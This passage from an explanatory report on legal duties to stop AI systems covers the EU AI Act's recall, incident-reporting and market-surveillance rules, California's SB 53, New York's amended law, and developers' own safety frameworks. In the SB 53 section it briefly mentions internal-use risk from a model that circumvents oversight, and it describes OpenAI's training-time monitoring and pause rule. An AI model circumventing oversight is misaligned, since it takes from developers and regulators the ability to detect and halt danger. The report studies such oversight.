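Importers and distributors must hold back a high-risk system if they have reason to think it doesn't conform to the Act's requirements (Articles 23(2) and 24(2)). A distributor that has already supplied such a system must repair, withdraw or recall it, or ensure that the provider, the importer or another responsible company does so (Article 24(4)). If the system presents a risk, an importer must inform the provider, its authorised representative and the authorities, while a distributor must inform the provider or importer, and also the authorities if it has already supplied the system.

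A company can also acquire the provider's full duty, as the supermarket did by giving a general chatbot a high-risk purpose. Article 25(1) lists two other ways this can happen, both involving systems that are already high-risk.

The simpler way to become the provider is to put one's own name or trademark on the system. A reseller that markets a recruitment tool under its own brand becomes the provider, even if it cannot change the code. The parties may allocate the obligations differently by contract.

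The other route is to make a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. Retraining the tool on one's own data could qualify, but adjusting a setting that the provider had assessed and documented would not.

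The new provider takes on all the obligations in Article 16, including the corrective actions of Article 20. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that the help it can expect from the original provider includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, where relevant. An original provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Switching the system off is not among the listed forms of help, but the original provider also owes "other assistance" that the new one needs to meet its obligations. A reseller that has to disable software on the original provider's servers could reasonably demand help under that provision.

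### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they occurred. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

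| Type of incident | Latest date for the report, counted from when the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. Ordinarily, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first.

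Reporting an incident does not stop a system, but Article 73(6) also requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities, but does not need their permission, before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts software updates, configuration changes and overwritten logs as possible alterations. This could conflict with Article 20, which may require the provider to repair the system immediately. The provider can avoid most of this conflict by cutting off access, keeping a copy of the faulty version and its logs, and telling the authority before it installs a repair.

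If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer with the necessary changes. The draft guidance treats a provider as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours, and gives the deployer 24 hours to send its own first notice. The draft does not set a specific time limit for "immediately" in Article 20.

For medical devices, and for providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, the AI Act requires reports only of incidents that breach fundamental rights (Article 73(9) and (10)). Incident reports generally go to the AI Office if one company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it (Article 75(1a)).

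According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. As of December 2026, the duty therefore seems to apply to no provider, though it is formally in force.

### A hospital's triage tool

Suppose that in 2029 a hospital's emergency department uses a tool that reads a nurse's notes and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A software firm built the tool on an AI laboratory's general-purpose model, first sold it in 2028, and runs it on its own servers for 40 hospitals. The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists emergency patient triage systems (point 5(d)). The firm is its provider, and the hospital is a deployer. The laboratory then updates its model, and the tool starts to underrate chest pain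 in older women.

On Monday, a nurse overrules the tool twice for the same kind of mistake. She is the designated overseer, so she stops it for the rest of her shift and tells her manager. The hospital now has reason to consider that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must suspend the tool throughout the department and inform the firm and the authority, which it can do without knowing anything about the update.

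Suppose instead that the nurse corrects the two ratings and tells nobody. On Tuesday, a patient with a low rating has a heart attack in the waiting room and goes into intensive care. The Commission's draft guidance gives a very similar example of indirect harm, in which a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The hospital must now suspend the tool and immediately inform the firm, then any importer or distributor and the authority. If the firm does not respond within 24 hours, the hospital takes over the reporting. It would apparently also take over the investigation, even though it doesn't have the model or the logs of the other 39 hospitals.

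The firm is much better placed to find the cause. It can compare the hospitals' records and see that the mistakes began with the update. It then has reason to consider that the tool no longer meets the accuracy requirement in Article 15, so it must take corrective action. Because the tool also presents a risk, the firm must investigate and notify the authority. If the laboratory still offers the older model, the firm may be able to switch back within hours. Otherwise it should disable the tool everywhere, because ending new sales would not protect patients in the 40 hospitals already using it.

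The laboratory can stop more than the firm or the deployer can, although it probably knows less about the patients than either. Articles 20 and 26 do not bind it, because it is neither the provider nor a deployer of the triage tool. Its written agreement with the firm under Article 25(4) may require it to give technical help, which could include access to the older model.

| Party | What it can switch off | Duty to stop under Articles 20 and 26 |
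|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The tool in her department | None personally; the duty is the hospital's |
| Hospital | Its own use of the tool | Suspend use |
| Software firm | The tool in all 40 hospitals | Repair, withdraw, disable or recall |
| Laboratory | The model, in every product that uses it | None |

If the tool ran on the hospitals' own computers, the firm could only ask them to switch it off, unless the firm had built in remote access. Article 26 does not expressly oblige a deployer to obey a provider's recall. A recall for safety reasons would give each hospital reason to suspect a risk, which would trigger its own duty to suspend use, but a hospital could ignore a recall over a harmless breach.

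Suspending the tool is also risky, because the hospital has to go back to sorting patients by hand. On a night with too few nurses, that might be more dangerous than using a tool with one known blind spot. Article 26(5) has no equivalent of SB 1047's clause on disruption to critical infrastructure. A hospital could argue that the tool's risk is still "reasonable and acceptable" if nurses check every woman with chest pain themselves, but it would be taking both a legal and a medical risk.

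If the tool is also a medical device, some of the firm's duties change. The firm would have to report the heart attack under the EU's medical device law, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, instead of Article 73. It might still have to report the pattern of errors against older women under the AI Act, as a breach of fundamental rights. The draft guidance would limit such reports to significant interference with rights on a large scale, and errors across 40 hospitals could well qualify. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit Article 20 for devices if device law gives equivalent protection. It cannot use that power to limit Article 26, so the hospital would still have to suspend the tool.

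If the hospital's own engineers had retrained the tool on local records, and the retraining counted as a substantial modification, the hospital would become the provider of its version and would have to correct or disable it under Article 20. The firm would remain the provider for the other 39 hospitals.

### Whether each side can wait for the other

One criticism is that dividing the duty to stop lets everyone leave it to someone else. The hospital assumes the maker will call if something is wrong, and the maker assumes the hospital will complain if it has a real problem. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers some evidence of this attitude. In it, a consultant who prepares deployers for the Act describes "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception about Article 26. This is one practitioner's experience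 of companies preparing for the law, and it does not show how they behave in an emergency.

The deployer's duty to suspend a system and the provider's duty to act on a risk are legally independent. A hospital with reason to suspect a risk must suspend the tool even if the provider insists that it works, and the provider must act on its own data even if no hospital has complained. The hospital's notice also goes to the authority, so the provider cannot hide a problem by ignoring it.

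The hospital and the firm can justify waiting more easily when the cause of the danger is in dispute. Suppose both blame the nurses for entering symptoms carelessly. The hospital can then say it need not suspend the tool because the danger does not come from using it according to the instructions. The firm can say it need not correct anything because the tool complies with the Act. Both positions are consistent, so the tool stays in use.

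The Act limits this loophole by also requiring providers to address reasonably foreseeable misuse in their risk management (Article 9(2)(b)). Hurried typing in an emergency department is highly foreseeable, so the firm would probably have to change the tool or its instructions. The hospital would still have to make its staff follow the instructions, but it could lawfully keep using the tool while retraining them. The criticism is therefore wrong about most dangers that come from the system itself. It is stronger where human error and software faults combine, and in the first days of a problem nobody may know which kind it is.

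### The provider as judge of its own system

The other criticism is that Article 20 leaves the provider to decide whether its own product has stopped conforming, and the provider has strong reasons to decide that it has not. Disabling the triage tool would cost the firm its income from 40 hospitals, and admitting a breach could lead to fines and lawsuits. For many systems the provider has also made the earlier judgments, including whether the system is high-risk. Horion, a lawyer, told Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, that self-assessment at that stage "significantly raises the stakes for providers" and requires sound and traceable legal judgment.

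Vague terms give a reluctant provider more discretion. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for leaving it unclear when an incident is serious enough to report. The Commission's draft guidance helps somewhat by counting an illness that requires a hospital stay as serious harm. Its test for fundamental rights, significant interference on a large scale, still requires a lot of judgement.

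The case for letting the provider decide is that it usually knows the system best, and that requiring an authority to approve every finding of non-conformity would delay urgent repairs. The Act also makes it risky for providers to ignore problems deliberately. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, which leaves a record of what they had reason to consider. A provider that ignored clear evidence could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover under Article 99(4), although the lower figure is the limit for smaller companies.

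The deployer is the better safeguard because it has to warn the authority whatever the provider thinks, but it can only report faults that it can see. A hospital is likely to notice if a patient has a heart attack in the waiting room. If it sees only three older women with chest pain in a week, though, it may never notice that the tool underrates the urgency of their cases. A supermarket is even less likely to notice a small bias in a ranking of job applicants. Such patterns show up mainly in data from many customers, and the provider may be the only one that has those data. If the provider looks at them and wrongly concludes that the breach is harmless, Article 20 does not require it to tell an authority.

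## Stopping rules that developers write for themselves

Article 20 of the EU AI Act lets a provider judge whether its own system still meets rules that the EU wrote. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave more to the company, because a large frontier developer also writes the rules that the state then holds it to. Of the two, only SB 53 is in force so far. The EU's partial counterpart for general-purpose models is a voluntary Code of Practice.

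### What SB 53 makes a developer write

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and obey a frontier AI framework. Under §22757.12(a), the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, such as capability thresholds, outside assessments and the security of unreleased weights. SB 53 does not mention shutdown, so a developer has to halt a model only if its own framework requires it. Such a rule would fit naturally under four of the ten topics.

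| Topic in §22757.12(a) | Stopping rule it could contain |
|---|---|
| (3) Mitigations for models with dangerous capabilities | Disable a function, or stop work until safeguards exist |
| (4) Review before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | Hold back the release |
| (8) Response to critical safety incidents | Take a released model offline |
| (10) Risks from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight | Suspend the model inside the company |

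None of the ten topics is specifically about whether to start or continue training. A developer could list a pause in training among its mitigations, but it could also cover every topic without mentioning training.

The wording of a framework determines how much it binds the developer. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that can help make biological weapons until two outside laboratories have confirmed that its safeguards work. If it releases the model after hearing from only one, it breaks the law. Another developer, which promises only that its leadership will "weigh external evidence" before a release, could release the same model on the same evidence and comply. Both frameworks seem lawful. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" (§22757.11(g)), so a page of aspirations might not qualify. Topic (4) also presupposes some kind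 of review before release. But SB 53 sets no level of risk at which the developer must withhold the model.

Companies' voluntary policies often went further. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies and listed "Conditions for Halting Deployment Plans" among their common elements. These are commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities appear before the right safeguards are ready. The California Legislature required developers to address several of the other common elements, including capability thresholds and the security of model weights, but not this one.

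A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (§22757.15). Even a company at SB 53's revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. If taking a model offline would cost a company a full day's revenue, breaking the framework could cost less than following it, unless a court found several violations. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations.

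Cities and counties cannot impose the missing shutdown duty themselves, because Section 5(f) of SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### How a developer can change its framework

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (§22757.12(b)). No one has to approve the change or accept the justification.

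Suppose a developer's framework bars the release of any model above a certain limit of hacking ability, and a new model exceeds that limit on 1 March. The developer raises the limit on 2 March, releases the model on 3 March and publishes the revised framework on 1 April. SB 53 appears to allow this, because it lets a developer change its framework before publishing the change. The Attorney General could still argue that the published version bound the developer in March.

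Other provisions make it harder to hide the change. The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the steps it took to fulfil the framework when it releases the model (§22757.12(c)(2)). It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance (§22757.12(e)), so it could not assure customers in mid-March that the old limit still applied. However, it may redact parts of the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security (§22757.12(f)), and could use this to withhold the exact test result that would trigger a halt. It would have to describe and justify the redaction where possible and keep the full text for five years.

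### How New York dropped its ban

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Developers could not change this stopping rule. SB 1047 had a similar ban, which also covered a developer's own use of a model.

Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers agree to amend it, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment of 27 March 2026 removed the ban and replaced the bill's "safety and security protocol" with California's frontier AI framework. It also removed an annual independent audit, which might have shown whether a developer was following its own document.

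The main argument for the change is uniformity. Cooley notes that most of the amendments align New York with California and that developers can now take largely the same approach to compliance in both states. Had the ban remained, a company could have complied with SB 53 and still been sued in New York over a risk that a court later found unreasonable. "Unreasonable" is also a vague standard for deciding whether to release a product worth billions of dollars.

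The argument for the ban is that it would have required a company to hold back a dangerous model even if the company's own framework was weak. New York did not have to give up the ban for the sake of uniformity, because a developer that follows the stricter of two state laws also complies with the looser one. The ban's vagueness is a better objection, but courts apply standards of reasonableness to other dangerous products, and the bill could have kept the ban while leaving the technical tests to developers.

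The amended act sets one condition for deployment. Before a large frontier developer builds, releases or runs a frontier model in New York, it must pay a fee and file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. The condition applies even to harmless models, and a developer that has met it could deploy a dangerous model without breaking the law if its own framework permitted the release.

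New York's law still differs from California's. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and its deadline for reporting most incidents is shorter. California protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations, but New York removed its bill's special protection for whistleblowers. That could matter for stopping rules, since a safety engineer may be the first to know that a company has ignored its own rules. New York's Department of Financial Services can consider additional publication requirements and could perhaps make developers publish their conditions for halting a model, but it would find it much harder to use a transparency law to set those conditions itself.

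### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not specify when providers of models with systemic risk must stop. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets a rule in its Safety and Security chapter. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory proceeds with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must first take appropriate measures, including, as necessary, not releasing the model, restricting its availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

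This is a fuller stopping rule than anything in SB 53. It covers training as well as release, and it applies to models that customers already use. Under Measure 4.1, the signatory still defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them and include a safety margin.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

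Signing the Code is voluntary and does not create separate legal duties. Under Article 55(2), a provider can rely on an approved code to demonstrate that it meets its obligations until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Providers that don't sign, such as Meta, have the same Article 55 duties as signatories such as Google, but must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. If a signatory kept a model on the market after finding its risks unacceptable, the Commission would have to find a breach of the Act, not just the Code, to fine it. The broken commitment would be strong evidence of such a breach. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine (Article 101(1)).

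### Which document the law can enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep the document they wrote for regulators separate from their own safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is voluntary. For SB 53, the company wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its capability tiers, mitigations, protection of model weights and incident response. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic said its voluntary policy would continue to set out what it considers best practice, even where that differs from legal requirements.

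The conditions under which Anthropic has promised to delay a model are therefore in a document that probably isn't enforceable under SB 53. The Attorney General could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy also meets the statutory definition of a framework, but Anthropic states in the policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense and addresses SB 53 elsewhere. The ban on misleading statements is easier to apply because it covers anything a frontier developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk.

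OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The document is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* remains its policy for the most serious risks and goes beyond legal requirements in places. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a single document and does not state whether it is the company's framework for SB 53.

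A company has a good reason to keep its own safety policy separate from the framework that SB 53 requires. The law penalises a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, so every firm promise in the framework adds to the company's potential liability. The same promise made outside it carries less risk. Anthropic and OpenAI give other reasons for the separation, including differences between their own definitions of risk and the statutory ones.

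### Holding back a release

OpenAI's legal document includes a stopping rule. If the risks that remain after safeguards exceed acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced them enough. Under SB 53, OpenAI has a legal duty to follow this rule unless it changes it.

A breach is hard to prove. OpenAI sorts capabilities into three tiers for several kinds of risk. In the highest tier for hacking, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. But a model that reaches a tier can still be released. OpenAI considers the tier, the safeguards and a safety margin, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has crossed a threshold. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would probably need internal records showing that OpenAI considered the risk unacceptable or skipped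 the assessment.

Google DeepMind has a similar rule for models that reach its "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. It releases such a model only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable. The review can consider what other companies have already released. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release adds little risk if a rival's public model is just as capable and has few safeguards.

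Anthropic no longer has a general rule of this kind. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks of its models and explains whether the benefits justify those risks. It firmly commits to delaying development and deployment in only two situations, and both require a "highly capable" model. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

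These two situations leave out the one that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing in cases like that.

### Pausing training

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It says it did so because a careful company that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

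The remaining requirement to delay a model depends heavily on the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that the second test is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. This clarification narrows the circumstances in which the company has to delay a model.

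Under its voluntary policy, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development when a model reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not it plans to release the model. If those safeguards do not exist, development presumably has to wait. In its legal document, OpenAI states that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which implies that other models may not be, but it does not explicitly prohibit developing or using them.

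Google DeepMind sets itself the fewest requirements during training. It requires safeguards against misuse before external release, but not before internal use or further development. For models that could accelerate AI research, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal uses, but still not before further development. It does require a model's weights to be secure before development continues, though it can accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches what other companies apply to similar models.

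### Withdrawing a model after release

None of the three companies' documents states a condition under which the company must take a released model offline. OpenAI has response teams that "mitigate and contain" incidents under a separate plan. Google DeepMind may revise its risk assessment after an incident and send material changes for internal review. Anthropic compares the risks and benefits of its released models in its periodic reports, and could withdraw a model on that basis.

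The three companies may well have good internal procedures for stopping a model. But SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and if OpenAI installed a filter instead of disabling the model, it is hard to see how a court could find that it had broken its promise to "mitigate and contain". In Europe, the Code of Practice gives all three companies a more specific commitment, because it lists withdrawal and recall among the measures to take when a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

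### Who decides inside the company

| Company | Who judges the risk | Who handles changes to the document | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | July 2026: narrower research threshold; full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | The legal department oversees them; a board committee and the Irish subsidiary's board review material ones | May 2026: first version of the legal framework |
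| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" review them | April 2026: new, lower capability levels and stronger recommended security |

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer cannot decide alone if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then both approve the risk report. This gives the trust something close to a veto when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest. Anthropic also publishes changes to its policy on or before the day they take effect, although SB 53 would allow it another 30 days.

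At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend anything from approving a release to demanding stronger safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. In the EU, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code, and a different OpenAI company is responsible for complying with SB 53 in California. So the Irish company's board could in principle decide that a model's risks are unacceptable in Europe while the same model stays available in California.

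Google DeepMind does not name the people or committee who decide. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The criticism seems fair, since the section is one short paragraph from which a regulator would learn almost nothing about who approved a dangerous release.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

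Developers sometimes stop without an order, as OpenAI recently did. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company attributed the slowdown to the evidence about Astra, an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and rapid progress in its own research.

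OpenAI also introduced a more precise stopping rule than any in its published frameworks. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level, the first model it had placed there. It released Astra two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

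OpenAI made this costly pause before any regulator required one, which is evidence against the view that self-written rules never affect what a company does. It is weaker evidence that the rules are sufficient. OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools, and the company expanded it only after the incident. OpenAI also decided alone when the safeguards were good enough, and the release came 27 days after the first public warning. The decision may have been right, but SB 53 gave no outsider a say in it.

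### Whether developers should write the rule

The best argument for this arrangement is that developers know what to measure and can correct their mistakes quickly. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If California had put the first version in a statute, the Legislature would have had to amend the law each time. Engineers should probably also set details such as a 30-minute deadline for investigating an alarm. Developers sometimes tighten their rules, too. Under its new capability levels, Google DeepMind begins its risk assessment earlier, for models that might cause significant but not severe harm.

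Still, this mainly supports letting developers write the technical tests. It does not show that they should also decide whether failing a test has any consequence. SB 1047 and New York's original bill separated these decisions by prohibiting deployment at unreasonable risk while leaving much of the method to the company.

Developers have also loosened their rules. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI later restored harmful manipulation in the document it wrote for SB 53 and the EU Code, though it calls its approach exploratory. It probably did so because the Code requires signatories to assess manipulation.

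Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment is the more important case. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, so the change broke no rule. But a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected competition to make the promise too hard to keep.

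Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition intensifies. The law does ensure this, because a developer that weakens its framework has to announce the change and explain why. The developer may lose customers, employees or political goodwill as a result, but the law does not prevent it from weakening the framework if it is willing to accept those losses.

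Anthropic may well be right that one company's pause could do little good if its rivals carry on. But the same reasoning is a strong argument for a rule that binds all developers, because then none would fall behind by stopping. Anthropic accepts this and writes that third parties should probably decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. In June 2026 it proposed a testing regime in which the US government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, would not have the power to block a deployment.

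## Orders by national market surveillance authorities in the EU

Under SB 53, a developer decides for itself whether to stop, but under the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority can also order the maker of a dangerous AI system to repair, withdraw or recall it. Authorities have had this power since 2 August 2026, but an order usually requires a breach of the Act, and most of the rules a company could breach do not apply yet.

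National market surveillance authorities can act against AI systems but not against the models they are built on. If a software firm's recruitment tool is dangerous because of a fault in a model supplied by an AI laboratory, the authority can make the firm take the tool off the market, but only the Commission can act against the model. The Commission's AI Office also has sole authority over certain systems, mainly those made by the developer of the underlying model.

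Several national bodies may share the work. The financial supervisor is normally the authority for a credit-scoring tool that a bank uses in lending (Article 74(6)). A data-protection authority or a similarly independent body covers systems used in policing or border control (Article 74(8)). Medical devices stay with the authority that already polices them, and if device law has an equivalent procedure, it replaces Articles 79 to 83 (Article 74(3) and (4)). *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, the EU's general law on market surveillance, also lets member states require an authority to get a court's approval before it uses a power (Article 14(3)).

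### From suspicion to an order

The procedure in Article 79 begins when an authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system does not have to be high-risk. The authority might act on a deployer's warning, its own checks or a complaint, which anyone can make under Article 85. It must take complaints into account, but a complainant cannot force it to issue an order.

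The authority must then evaluate whether the system complies with all of the Act's requirements, even those that seem unrelated to the danger, and pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. If fundamental rights are at risk, it must also work with the public bodies that protect them, such as an equality body.

For a high-risk system, the provider must give the authority full access to the documentation and training data. The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other methods have failed. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about the laboratory's model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days (Article 75(3)). The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation as a whole, so the evaluation is probably the slowest step.

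If the authority finds a breach, it must without undue delay order the company to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days or any shorter limit in other product law. Article 79(2), read literally, does not require the breach to have caused the danger. An authority that suspected a chatbot of harming teenagers, but found only that it failed to identify itself as an AI, could order the company to fix that. The authority probably could not order a recall for that alone, because it must use its powers proportionately.

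Under Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation, a company must have at least 10 working days to respond before the authority issues an order. The authority must state the order's exact grounds and how to appeal. In an urgent case, it can issue the order immediately, hear the company afterwards and promptly review its decision. It can also give the company much less than 15 working days to comply. Once it has found a breach, it could therefore lawfully require the company to disable a dangerous tool by the next day.

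Although one country's authority issues the order, the company must correct every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU (Article 79(4)). If the authority thinks the breach extends beyond its territory, it must inform the Commission and the other member states of its findings and what it has ordered.

If the company does not take adequate action in time, the authority must act itself (Article 79(5)). It can prohibit or restrict the system's availability on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. These measures are provisional because other countries and the Commission can still object, but Article 79 does not suspend them in the meantime.

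### Objections from other countries and the Commission

The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states of its provisional measures and explain the breach, the risk and the company's arguments. If nobody objects within three months of receiving the notification, the measures count as justified, and the authorities in every other member state must restrict the system on their own markets without undue delay.

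If another authority objects to the measure, or the Commission thinks it is contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the company and the authority that took the measure, then decides under Article 81 whether to uphold it. If the Commission upholds the measure, all member states must take appropriate restrictive measures. If it rejects the measure, the national authority must withdraw it. The time limits are shorter for practices prohibited by Article 5.

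| Step | Most breaches | Prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|
| Company's hearing | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | Same |
| Company's deadline to comply | At most 15 working days | Same |
| Objections from authorities or the Commission | 3 months from notification | 30 days from notification |
| Commission's decision in a dispute | 6 months from notification | 60 days from notification |

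The Commission's time limit runs from the notification, not from the objection, so if an objection arrives on the last day allowed for objections, the Commission has only half of its period left.

Suppose an authority finishes evaluating a new recruitment tool on 3 January 2028 and finds that it breaches the high-risk rules. Leaving public holidays aside, the software firm has until 17 January to respond. If the authority issues an order that day, the firm has until 7 February to comply. If the firm refuses, the authority can ban the tool on 8 February. If the authority notifies the other authorities the same day, they have until 8 May to object, and the Commission has until 8 August to decide. The tool is off the market in one country throughout those six months. Elsewhere, the firm has a legal duty to correct it, but may well ignore that duty too, having already defied one authority.

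The Act does not specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline. The national ban would presumably stay in force, because the authority has to lift it only if the Commission finds it unjustified.

### What an authority can act on in December 2026

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so an authority using Article 79 must for now rely mainly on the prohibited practices in Article 5 and the transparency rules in Article 50. The transparency rules require, for example, that people know when they are talking to an AI system. A company can usually comply by adding a notice, so a breach of these rules is unlikely to lead to a recall.

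Article 5 gives authorities a stronger basis for stopping a system. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a company sells an app for this purpose, an authority can order it off the market and use the faster objection procedure. The case is less clear for a general image generator that people misuse, because the ban covers such a generator only if it lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce these images without significant technical modification. An authority might therefore order better filters and leave the generator running.

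### Systems in the wrong category

A provider whose system has a use listed in Annex III can decide that the system is not high-risk because it performs only a minor task. Article 80 lets an authority challenge that decision. For example, a firm might claim that its recruitment tool only sorts files when it actually ranks applicants. If the authority concludes that the tool is high-risk, it must order the firm to meet the high-risk requirements and take appropriate corrective action.

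The authority does not have to show that the tool is dangerous. It sets the deadline for compliance, and Article 80 has no 15-day maximum. If the firm does not take adequate action, the authority can ban or recall the tool under the procedure in Article 79(5) to (9). The firm also faces a fine if it misses the deadline or misclassified the tool to avoid the rules.

Authorities can search the EU's database of AI systems for suspicious classifications. In July 2026, the EU reduced the information providers must enter, but providers must still document their reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it.

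Article 83 covers formal faults in high-risk systems, such as missing CE marking or technical documentation. The authority first orders the provider to correct the fault. If the fault persists, the authority must take proportionate measures to restrict or prohibit the system, or to have it withdrawn or recalled.

Articles 80 and 83 are in force but will have little or no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. Separately, Article 76 lets authorities suspend or end real-world tests of high-risk systems, for example after a serious incident.

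### High-risk systems that comply but are still dangerous

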